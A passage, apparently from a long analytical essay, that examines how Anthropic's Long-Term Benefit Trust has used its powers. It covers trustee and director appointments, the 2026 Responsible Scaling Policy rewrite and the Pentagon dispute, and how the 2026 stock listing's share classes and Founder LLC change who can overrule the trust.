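Anthropic could produce some of the evidence itself by publishing a plan for replacing its chief executive and a commitment to give staff reasons for any dismissal. One critic on a safety forum has suggested that Amodei tell employees in advance that he would not fight the board if it tried to remove him, and that they should not fight it for him. He could still change his mind, but employees could hold him to what he had said.

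## Whether the trust has used its powers

Nobody has tried to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, so predictions about how its staff and suppliers would react rest mostly on what happened at OpenAI. But the trust has had three years to choose directors, ask questions and object. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 but would not yet recommend it as a model for others because "we are empiricists and want to see how it works". Almost all the results that outsiders can see are appointments.

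### Trustees and the directors they chose

Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | – |
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
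| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US, later the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | By August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | – |

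Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to an Anthropic notice quoted on AI Lab Watch. Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". The next trustee joined 18 months after Matheny left.

The trust was designed for five trustees, but it has had five for only about three months since Anthropic announced it. The number fell to three in April 2024, stayed there for 14 months, and has since moved between three and four. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's position before Anthropic's listing, counted three trustees and wondered whether investors had voted to shrink the trust, but ordinary vacancies are a likelier explanation. When Cuéllar left, Anthropic said the trust would choose a successor under its normal process, which implies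 that his seat still existed.

Four outsiders have joined Anthropic's board since the trust began. Anthropic credited the trust with electing three of them.

| Director | Background | Joined | Elected by | Board size afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data company Confluent | 29 May 2024 (left 22 May 2026) | The trust | 4 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | 28 May 2025 | The trust | 5 |
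| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; White House official in Trump's first term | 13 February 2026 | Not stated | 6 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 14 April 2026 | The trust | 7 |

Liddell is the uncertain case. In announcing his appointment, Anthropic (2026) said only that stockholders and the trust elect the board between them.

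No announcement shows the trust using its power to remove a director. Luke Muehlhauser, who had represented the first investors, left the board in May 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and Kreps announced his departure on LinkedIn.

### When the trust gained its majority

In November 2024, the trust gained the right to fill a third seat on the five-member board, and so a majority, but the trustees did not use that right until much later.

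Vox had expected the trust to choose its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Kreps's appointment until May 2024, shortly after Stein-Perlman published a post saying the trust might be powerless. One reader was about 75 percent confident that the appointment was late and that Anthropic had announced it then to save face. Stein-Perlman thought the timing was either a coincidence or the result of questions inside the company. The reader later became less suspicious, accepting that the appointment had probably been in preparation for some time.

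Anthropic announced Muehlhauser's departure along with Kreps's arrival, so the board still had four members instead of the planned five. Stein-Perlman saw nothing suspicious in this but wished someone focused on safety had replaced Muehlhauser. The board stayed at four for a year, until Hastings joined.

On 14 April 2026, Anthropic said that with Narasimhan's appointment "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". A majority of the seven-member board is four, and Anthropic had named only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan as the trust's choices. The fourth must have been either Liddell or Daniela Amodei.

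Kingston first assumed it was Liddell. If so, the trust had two of five directors from May 2025 and three of six from February 2026, and first reached a majority in April 2026, 17 months after it gained the right to one.

Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei, and Kingston came to agree. Stein-Perlman believed that control of her seat had passed from the common stockholders to the trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had left her in it, though he could not recall a clean source. On this account, the trust had three of the five directors when Hastings joined in May 2025. It lost its majority when Liddell joined the following February and regained it when Narasimhan did.

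Stein-Perlman's explanation fits the original plan, under which the trust was to take over her seat. But it would be odd to call a co-founder "Trust-appointed" merely because the trustees had not replaced her. The trust's majority would also be less useful, because until the trustees used their legal power to replace her, that majority would depend on the chief executive's sister.

The trust lost its majority when Kreps left, 38 days after Anthropic announced it. By Kingston's count, the trust then had three of the six directors. Kingston had seen no timetable for replacing Kreps, and he found it strange that Anthropic's main description of the trust still described its majority as a future event.

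Anthropic had promised the majority by May 2027 and kept that promise more than a year early. Critics, though, were comparing the trust's record with what it had been entitled to do since 2024.

Anthropic's reasons for phasing in the trust's power explain why the trust did not receive all its seats in 2023, but not why the trustees waited to fill seats they already controlled. Anthropic did not explain the wait when it announced the appointment of Kreps or Narasimhan.

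There are innocent explanations. Anthropic had spent a year finding the first trustees, and a good director may be just as hard to find. For much of the period, three trustees with demanding jobs had to do the search. They may also have been satisfied with Daniela Amodei and chosen to leave her on the board. Less flatteringly, they may have seen no urgency, or not wanted to impose directors on a company that was doing well. The dates fit all of these explanations.

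### Experience of business, government and AI safety

Matheny and Christiano were the trustees with the strongest backgrounds in AI safety, and both had left by the time the trust elected its first director. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2024 that it might be "quite concerning" if nobody with similar expertise replaced them while the trust put people from outside AI safety on the board, which is roughly what happened. Kingston thought in 2026 that the trust could represent foreign policy and economic disruption well but had less to offer on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on the danger of losing control of them. He noted Bernanke as a partial exception because Bernanke had endorsed *If Everyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everybody.

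An endorsement shows that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but he would still have trouble judging whether a particular model test was sound. The trustees' most important job may be to notice when the company's evidence of safety is weak, and Christiano could have done that from the technical details.

The announcements of new directors also did little to reassure people who were worried about expertise. *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* emphasised his experience of building technology businesses and Anthropic's growing number of corporate customers. Kreps said he looked forward to helping "expand the business" and to raising standards for responsible deployment. Shah said Kreps would guide Anthropic through its growth while upholding its commitment to safe systems. Someone who had expected the trust to counterbalance commercial pressure could reasonably wonder why it first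 chose another technology chief executive.

Anthropic's reply is that AI will affect much more than technology, so the trustees need varied experience. In announcing the trustees, it cited national security for Fontaine, economics for Bernanke, and law and diplomacy for Cuéllar. The Bernanke announcement described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The Next Web's report on his appointment, *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026), noted that critics still questioned the structure he was joining.

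Anthropic also has a more specific argument for some of the directors. Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. A drug company has to run trials and satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug, so he is used to waiting for evidence before selling a profitable product. In the dispute over a model that might help make a biological weapon, a director with that background might well ask for three more months of testing, and he would understand some of the biology. He and Liddell, whose career has been in finance and government, are the members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL in October 2026.

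The OpenAI crisis is some reason to choose experienced executives as directors. OpenAI's board included Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the world's leading AI researchers, but it did not prepare staff or investors for Altman's dismissal. Hastings ran Netflix for over 25 years and has served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. He would probably give more than one sentence of explanation when dismissing a chief executive, and investors would take him seriously. But he may also sympathise with a founder whose directors want to slow him down.

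A board of seven has room for both kinds of experience, and so does a trust with vacancies. Appointing one alignment researcher would have been easy for the trustees and would have addressed most of the complaint. The best candidates may have conflicts of interest, because many of them work for AI companies or hold their stock, and the trust had already lost its first two to government and policy work. But the trustees had more than two years to find somebody.

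### The February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's set of rules on the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. The 2023 version gave the trust a right to information. Anthropic promised to share its safety evaluation results promptly with the board and the trust. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to both every quarter on how well the company was following the policy, and sooner if something went seriously wrong. Stein-Perlman welcomed these rules but considered them much less important than power over board seats.

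The trustees had no veto over changes to the policy. Under the version that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. The trustees should therefore have heard about a change and had a chance to comment, but the directors could approve it over their objections. The trustees' remedy was to replace the directors they had elected.

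A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of safety campaigners, later included the rewrite in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Dario Amodei's reply. Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he described as weaker than the policy and lacking binding rules for models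 that Anthropic uses only internally.

Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He also described them as part of a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for its competitors by showing that a company can develop AI responsibly. He said this works much better if the company setting the example is at the frontier, which implies that a company that pauses alone may lose its influence over the others while they carry on.

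If Amodei is right, the old pledge could have made the world less safe, and a trustee who cared only about preventing catastrophe might have supported dropping it. But a company is most tempted to release an unsafe model when a competitor is close behind, and that is when the pledge was supposed to hold. The new rule lets Anthropic drop the restraint in that situation.

The rewrite is a good test of the trust because it concerned catastrophic risk and competitive pressure, and Anthropic created the trust for decisions of that kind.

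The trustees had limited means of stopping the policy change through the board. The six directors at the time were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Kreps, Hastings and Liddell. If approval needed a simple majority, three directors could have blocked it, so Kreps and Hastings, the only two that Anthropic had clearly credited to the trust, would have needed one more vote.

The trust gained its board majority seven weeks after the rewritten policy took effect. If Stein-Perlman is right about Daniela Amodei's seat, the trust had also held a majority until Liddell joined, 11 days before the policy took effect. I would not read much into that interval, because a majority that included her was unlikely to defeat a proposal from her brother. The slow appointments matter more, because trustees who had filled three seats with independent directors by early 2025 would have been in a much stronger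 position for this decision.

The trustees seem to have said nothing publicly about the rewrite, so outsiders cannot tell whether they agreed with Amodei's reasoning or objected in private and lost. Boards rarely publish how each director voted, and a director who loses an argument usually supports the result in public.

Statements that trustees made at other times do not settle the matter. When Anthropic (2026) announced the departures of Bahl and Robinson that January, nearly five weeks before the new policy took effect, Robinson said he was impressed by how far the company's commitment to safety had endured as it grew. In the Narasimhan announcement in April, Shah talked about balancing stockholders' interests against the mission but did not mention the policy. Kreps left the board three months after the rewrite, but nothing connects the two events.

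The rewrite does show that the trust did not stop Anthropic's leaders from withdrawing a commitment that many people in the safety community had valued. It is not known whether the trust tried. A private objection that changed nothing would be little better than agreement for someone deciding whether to rely on the trust, but it would matter to anyone judging the trustees, since it would show that they had recognised the problem and lacked the votes.

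### The dispute with the Department of War

The week the new policy took effect, Anthropic was in an open dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) includes the designation in a timeline of the company's first six months of 2026, which ends with the White House shutting down Anthropic's flagship models in June.

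In his reply to Calvin, Amodei cited the clash as one of several decisions that had helped safety and cost Anthropic a lot commercially. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions on the list had been expensive, but thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's executives will give up money and political favour for some principles. It is much weaker evidence about the trust, because Amodei wanted to keep the limits and nobody had to overrule him. The trustees' power over directors matters most when the executives want to do something the trustees oppose.

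The trust was also designed to withstand pressure from investors, but the government could cancel contracts or restrict the company's products without winning a stockholder vote, and the trustees could do nothing about either. *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, argues that the Pentagon "captured the mission before Wall Street had a chance". "Captured" seems wrong, since Anthropic refused the department's demands. But the post is right that a trust built to restrain investors does not restrain a government.

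The trust could have helped indirectly. If investors had decided the limits were costing too much and wanted directors who would accept the department's terms, they could not have replaced Kreps or Hastings without overriding the trust. That would have given the board some protection while it held out. No investor is known to have tried this, so the protection remains untested.

The trustees could also have advised the company, and they were well qualified to do so on this subject. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Cuéllar had served on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. Anthropic says the trustees advise its board and leaders on critical decisions, particularly those involving the risks and social effects of AI, so it would be surprising if nobody had consulted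 them. But it has not said what they advised. Their backgrounds do not show which side they took, because knowing the Pentagon well might have made them either firmer about the limits or keener to compromise.

In February, Anthropic's executives loosened one safety commitment and held to another, and the trustees did not visibly resist either decision. The trustees may have agreed with the executives both times, or they may have had little influence. None of Calvin's nine criticisms is about the trust, nor are any of the examples Mowshowitz lists from Amodei's reply. Amodei was defending the company's conduct and had no particular reason to mention the trustees, but a case in which they had changed a decision would have been useful to cite.

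thesythesis.ai also says that the trust can ask for an outside review of the risk reports that Anthropic now writes under its policy. If that is correct, it is one power the trustees could use in public without removing anybody. A published request would show that they were dissatisfied with the company's evidence, or at least wanted somebody independent to check it.

A different concern is that Cuéllar left the trust to work for Anthropic. By August 2026 he had become the company's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of its policy work and its relationships with governments. He had been a trustee for about seven months, including the weeks of the rewrite and the clash with the Pentagon. In January, Anthropic had said he would leave Carnegie that summer to run two programmes at Stanford, and Social Science Space (2026) reported that he started at one of them in July.

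Cuéllar stepped down from the trust to take a senior job at Anthropic, and there is no sign that he acted improperly as a trustee. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the prospect of a senior job there can be worth more than a modest holding of stock. Future trustees now know that such a job is possible. The trustees could address this by agreeing not to work for Anthropic for a year or two after they leave. If the Trust Agreement already has such a rule, it did not stop Cuéllar from taking the job.

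## Who can overrule the trust since Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing

The trustees made these choices under voting rules that Anthropic has since replaced. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1 registration statement, which described new classes of stock and a new way of choosing directors. Those terms took effect with the listing. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the company and its co-founders sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, and that a private placement brought the total raised to $107.3 billion. Trading began on 19 November.

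Before the listing, debate about the trust mostly concerned outside investors. AI Lab Watch objected in 2024 that Anthropic's stockholders could "apparently overrule, modify, or abrogate the Trust". The new terms leave outside investors very little power to overrule the trust and give the seven co-founders much more.

### Five classes of stock

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's value and a vote. Anthropic has separated the two, so Class A and Class N stock carry the financial value, while Classes E, F and T carry only votes.

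| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders, including the founders | General stockholder matters, at one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
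| T | The trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of the Class T directors, and generally nothing else | No |

A Class N share generally converts to Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of stock in the private placement, about 120 million shares at the listing price. If Nvidia later sold them on the stock market, the buyers would get votes that Nvidia did not have.

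Anthropic's Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, whereas founders of other technology companies often hold shares with ten votes each and lose control gradually as they sell. If 10 billion Class A shares existed, the Class F share would count for about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares, that number would rise to about 11.04 billion. Anthropic told investors that the founders' voting rights do not depend on their financial stake and will not shrink, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

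The founders could therefore sell or give away nearly all their stock and keep control. They have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and under the usual arrangement they would have lost most of their votes by doing so. A founder who has given away her shares has less to gain from a hasty launch, but also less to lose if her decisions ruin the company, which is one reason investors usually want the people in charge to own stock.

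The founders' voting power is probably higher than 50.1 percent, because they also own Class A shares. The holdings that Financial Express lists for the seven add up to about 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the listing price. Based on its expected value before the listing, the company had roughly 13 billion shares, excluding stock options and the like. If all of those shares voted, the founders' own shares would add six or seven points to the 50.1. The increase could be larger, because Class N shares do not vote, or smaller, because the founders' totals include some stock options. When all seven agree, they probably cast about 55 percent of the general vote.

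### How seven founders cast one vote

Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each founder who remains a member has one vote, and a majority decides how to cast the Class F share, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on an early copy of the filing. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1 percent of the general vote.

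A majority of the founders directs all of their 50.1 percent of the vote. If they split four to three in favour of a board candidate, the four cast the full 50.1 percent for her. The three who lost can vote only their own Class A shares against her, and they would fail even if every other stockholder joined them, because all the Class A stock together has 49.9 percent.

This makes Dario Amodei less powerful than some founders of listed companies. He needs three of the other six to agree with him, or two more if his sister does. The Straits Times contrasted this with SpaceX, whose recent listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. But the seven have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, and some have known each other for more than a decade, so outsiders have little reason to expect many split votes.

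Benjamin Mann is not a member. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledged in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder. Protos reports that he has no part in the 50.1 percent.

Seven founders cannot tie if they all vote, but they will not always be seven.

| Founders still in Founder LLC | Votes needed to direct the Class F share | Possible tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
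| 7 | 4 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 3 | 2–2 |

The table stops at four because, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the Class F stock disappears once most of the co-founders have gone. If "most" means four departures, three people could control the general vote before the stock disappears.

A tie produces no majority, and if nobody then cast the Class F share, the result would depend on the kind of vote. Under Delaware's default rules, a change to the certificate of incorporation needs a majority of all outstanding votes, so it would fail. Directors, by default, need only more votes than their rivals, so the Class A stockholders would choose them. A tie-breaking rule in Founder LLC's agreement would prevent such a deadlock, and the founders have an obvious reason to want one.

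### The seven board seats

The prospectus describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors and other stockholders elect another three, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Founder LLC has 50.1 percent of the votes for the second three, so the founders choose them. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

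Anthropic wrote on the cover of the S-1 that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who will be a majority of the board's authorised members. That majority is four of seven, including the seventh seat. The word "generally" allows for an important exception.

The trust can no longer choose a majority of the board alone, as it had been promised. Under the 2023 plan it would choose three of five directors. It still chooses three alone, but out of seven, so to get a majority the trustees also need a nominee whom the founders' committee will accept.

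Anthropic's nominating committee can include a founder because the trust elects most of the company's directors. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder elects most of the directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. This gives the founders a way to limit the trust's power over the board.

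There can be good reasons to have a founder on the committee. Many boards want directors who can work together, and a seventh director whom both sides trusted could settle arguments that would otherwise split the board. She would also be hard to bully, since the trustees could not remove her without the committee's consent. But a nominee the Amodeis would accept is less likely to vote to dismiss one of them, and the trustees know this when they draw up their list.

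Anthropic promised the trust a majority of the authorised seats, but a vacancy could leave it without a majority of the sitting directors. If the trustees and the committee cannot agree on anyone for the seat they must fill together, the board has six members, three from each side. A long vacancy in that seat would not be surprising, because the trustees took 17 months or more to fill seats that they controlled outright.

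The trust had four of its intended five trustees when Anthropic filed. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined on 21 October. The others were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. The Class T stock is a single share, so the trustees have to agree on how to vote it.

The trust can still dismiss the chief executive only through its directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. Those directors now need a fourth vote from the seat the two sides share.

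### Who can change or end the trust

Outside investors can't overrule the trust by winning an ordinary vote. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that buyers of Class A stock could not change the outcome of a stockholder vote or director election "regardless of how they vote". A proposal put to stockholders generally fails if Founder LLC opposes it.

The founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together, according to Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who read the S-1 closely for his newsletter. His summary implies that the founders cannot do it alone. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E, since employees who own Class A shares already vote on general matters and a separate class is useful only if some questions need the staff's agreement. The cover of the S-1 does not list the "limited matters" on which Class E votes, and neither the cover nor Mowshowitz's summary gives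 the majority needed to end the trust.

If the rule requires only a bare majority of the employees' votes, a popular chief executive in a dispute with the trustees could probably get it, but if it requires 85 percent, a few hundred worried researchers could stop him.

Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on any change to the certificate that would harm its rights, so the trust could refuse to approve a change that stripped Class T of its powers. An override has to get round that vote, perhaps through a term already in the certificate or through the Trust Agreement. AI Lab Watch found that, under the older certificate, a vote to change the trust had to reach a "Transfer Approval Threshold". The name suggests that the same vote could move the Class T stock to a new holder. The S-1 provides for a similar transfer. According to KSL, if the stock passes to someone with no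 commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors must still follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic said it made plans of this kind to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

If the trust lost its stock, the main legal protection left would be the directors' balancing duty, which is hard to enforce. The listing has made it easier to sue, because shareholders now need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at $83. The old minimum, 2 percent of the company's stock, would be worth over $20 billion at that price. A handful of early employees could bring a case, and so could many funders in the safety community who bought stock early.

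The table compares the position just before the listing with the present one. The older figures are the thresholds that applied from November 2025.

| | Just before the listing | Since the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside investors without the founders | Could override the trust if they reached 85% of the general votes, which they probably could not | Cannot win a general vote |
| The founders | Six of the seven needed for a group vote | Four of the seven direct the Class F share in ordinary votes |
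| Employees | Voted only if they owned voting stock | Hold Class E, and can overrule the trust together with the founders, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Directors the trust elects without anyone's consent | Three of a planned five | Three of seven |

The trust may have lost some protection in a way the second row doesn't show. Under the old group vote, any two founders could stop the other five from overriding the trust. If Founder LLC decides overrides by ordinary majority, stopping one would take four founders. Requiring more founders to agree on questions about the trust would restore some of the old protection.

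### When outside investors want the trust gone

Suppose that in 2028 Anthropic delays a profitable model and its share price falls by a third. A group of pension funds and hedge funds blames the trust and asks stockholders to vote to abolish it. Every stockholder outside Founder LLC supports the proposal, including employees with Class A shares.

The funds lose whether the founders vote their own Class A shares against the proposal, which leaves the funds with perhaps 43 or 44 percent, or have already sold those shares, which leaves them with 49.9 percent. The funds cannot buy more stock, because there is no more to buy. Persuading Google and Amazon to sell would not help either, because the votes that Class N stock gains when it changes hands only divide the same 49.9 percent among more people.

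Next, the funds try to replace directors, but they cannot choose any. Founder LLC decides the elections for three seats, and the trust fills three others and nominates a candidate for the last.

A rich bidder could not overrule the trust either. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's very high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong person to own the company. He said a public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. Anthropic's directors may lawfully turn down a high price. If the bidder bought all the Class A stock without their agreement, it would own most of the company's value but still lose every general vote.

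Anthropic told investors that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a tender offer (a bid made directly to stockholders) or an attempt to remove directors. It also warned that its decisions could conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests". People who bought at $83 a share had been told they could not control the company, and demand was nearly seven times the number of shares available.

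Investors can still sell their stock, which would reduce the value of employees' equity, or refuse to fund the next round of computing. Both actions put pressure on staff and directors without requiring a vote, so the Class F share does not prevent either.

### When the founders and the trustees disagree

In the earlier example of a dispute over a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, Amodei and the other founders want to launch, while the trust's three directors want three more months of testing.

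If the founders' three directors vote to launch and three others vote against, the seventh director decides the matter. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is tied and the motion fails. A tie lets the chief executive launch if he may do so unless the board stops him, but it delays the launch if he needs the board's approval. A rule on whether he needs that approval might matter more to the outcome than the thresholds people have argued about since 2024.

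If the seventh director sides with the trust, the board orders the delay by four votes to three. The founders cannot use their Class F share to remove the trust's directors, because it carries no vote on those seats. They can wait for the seventh director to leave and refuse to let the trust replace her, or they can ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholder meeting, and a listed company must also send its stockholders an explanation of what they are voting on. Unless the certificate lets stockholders act in writing without a meeting, the founders could not overrule the trust as quickly as OpenAI's staff and investors reversed its board's decision, which took five days. The delay would give the trustees a chance to make their case to the staff.

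At OpenAI, staff who wanted Altman back had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's staff could vote against the trust and keep their jobs. That would make it easier for them to side with a popular chief executive, but also to side against him, since a researcher who thought the launch was dangerous could vote to keep the trust without becoming a public dissenter. One reader who argued with AI Lab Watch in 2024 wanted employees to have extra weight in any such vote because they were more likely than Amazon to care about safety. Class E partly does this, although the employees would be voting on a dispute between their bosses and a group most of them have never met.

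The trustees could give in before anyone called a vote if they believed that most staff would support the founders. Stein-Perlman and Fried both expected the older override to work this way. But in 2024 the trustees had to guess what a scattered group of investors might do, and now they can meet most of the relevant people in Anthropic's offices.

The trustees could also be the reckless side in a disagreement. They might choose directors who want faster growth, or who would sell the company to a government contractor. The founders' committee could refuse such a person the seventh seat, and the founders' three directors would vote against the plan. People who trust the Amodeis more than they trust Bernanke or Fontaine on AI risk may therefore think the new terms are safer than the old ones.

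### When most of the founders have left

Once most of Anthropic's founders are gone, along with the Class F stock, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL. With seven directors, there would be two groups of two and one of three, and only one group would come up for election each year. Companies once used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

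Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, and the division of board seats supports his view. The trust would keep its three directors. The founders would no longer control the nominating committee, so the trust would probably find it much easier to fill the seventh seat with the person it wanted. Class A stockholders would choose only three of the seven directors, and if those three were spread across the three groups, replacing them all would take three annual elections.

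But the founders could no longer vote down a proposal against the trust, so the trust might be most exposed to investors just when it had the most power over the board. The Class A stockholders would have all the general votes, and a fund that had been outvoted in 2028 could try again. Whether it could end the trust would depend on the majority the certificate requires, a question AI Lab Watch raised about the old certificate.

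This could take decades, because the founders are mostly in early or middle career and Founder LLC gives them a reason to stay. It could also happen quickly if four of them quit in a quarrel or left to start another company, as they did in 2020. The trustees would then gain a board majority during a crisis, with fewer senior people left who knew how the technology worked.

### What critics say about the new terms

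Protos said that seven people was already a worryingly small number and that four could be enough. It added that public stockholders would have to take the founders' fitness on faith. Anthropic says in the prospectus that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They did give up money and influence at OpenAI in a disagreement over how to develop AI, which is better evidence for that claim than most founders can offer. But they cannot be voted out, so their stewardship depends on their not changing. Anthropic also conceded in the prospectus that the interests of Founder LLC, the trust and individual co-founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

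Mowshowitz wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kingston had made a similar complaint. The S-1 again lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four trustees in October was known mainly for it. Stubbs is the closest to what Mowshowitz wants. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so he has spent years judging whether surprising measurements are real, a skill the trustees will need if they are given ambiguous test results.

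Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its founders' willingness to make sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. Amodei had called in September for AI companies to pace their progress, but Mowshowitz took from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The only step it would take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic did tell investors that its public benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to them, as NDTV Profit reported, so the filing contains some of what he found lacking. Prospectuses are also rarely bold, because lawyers write them to avoid lawsuits. But the founders' willingness to make sacrifices for safety matters more now that they hold most of the votes and investors can no longer block them.

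Gadinis made the narrower legal point that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors" and will have to remove them if it disagrees with them. He added that it "may not be able to remove a majority", which is correct if the committee protects the seventh director. Anthropic might reply that it never wanted the trustees to manage the company, as its lawyers said in 2023. That would address the point about everyday decisions, but it would not explain why the founders should have a say in the seat that decides whether the trust has a majority.

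Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubted that anyone could tell whether the arrangement was working. People in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity", she said, and may not ask the right questions about how to measure it. She expected the real test to come when the public benefit became costly. Gadinis was more hopeful, because a listed company has to disclose more and answer investors' questions. But quarterly reports are much less likely to disclose that three directors asked for more testing and were overruled than to show what Anthropic earns and owes.

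Reuters asked Anthropic in September about the founders' votes and in October about the board's future, and the company declined to comment both times. Its replies to critics therefore come mostly from a legal document it wrote before some of the criticism appeared.

### What the listing settled about investors, and what it opened about founders

The new terms address much of Stein-Perlman's objection about large investors, whose combined votes would fall short of half the general vote. Fried and Reiter had praised the override as a safeguard for investors. On that view, the listing weakened investors' protection, because they can no longer use the override without the founders.

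His complaint about secrecy also applies less now. In 2024 he had to order the certificate from Delaware to learn what each class of stock does, but anyone can now read this on the cover of a public filing. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate.

The new dispute is about whether a trust can restrain founders who share control of its board majority. The safety community mostly argued about investors because it assumed that Anthropic's leaders and the trustees would want the same thing. The terms of the listing work well if that is true. But if a founder changed his mind about the risks, or became convinced that Anthropic had to win a race no matter what, the trustees would need the seventh director to stop him. The committee that has to approve that director includes his president. The trustees would also need enough employees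 to refuse him an override.

Anthropic could narrow the dispute without rewriting its certificate. The nominating committee could promise to reject a trust nominee only for stated reasons, such as a conflict of interest, and to publish those reasons. Daniela Amodei could step down from the committee, leaving it to directors who are not founders. The founders could agree that Founder LLC will not vote to end the trust unless at least six of them agree, as the old group vote required.

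## Whether the safety community came to rely on Anthropic

Anthropic's founders depended on the safety community for staff and early money before they held most of the company's votes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the first employees came from the community, and that Anthropic counted it among its closest allies for most of the company's history. By the time the stock began trading in November 2026, some well-known people in the community were calling the company a threat.

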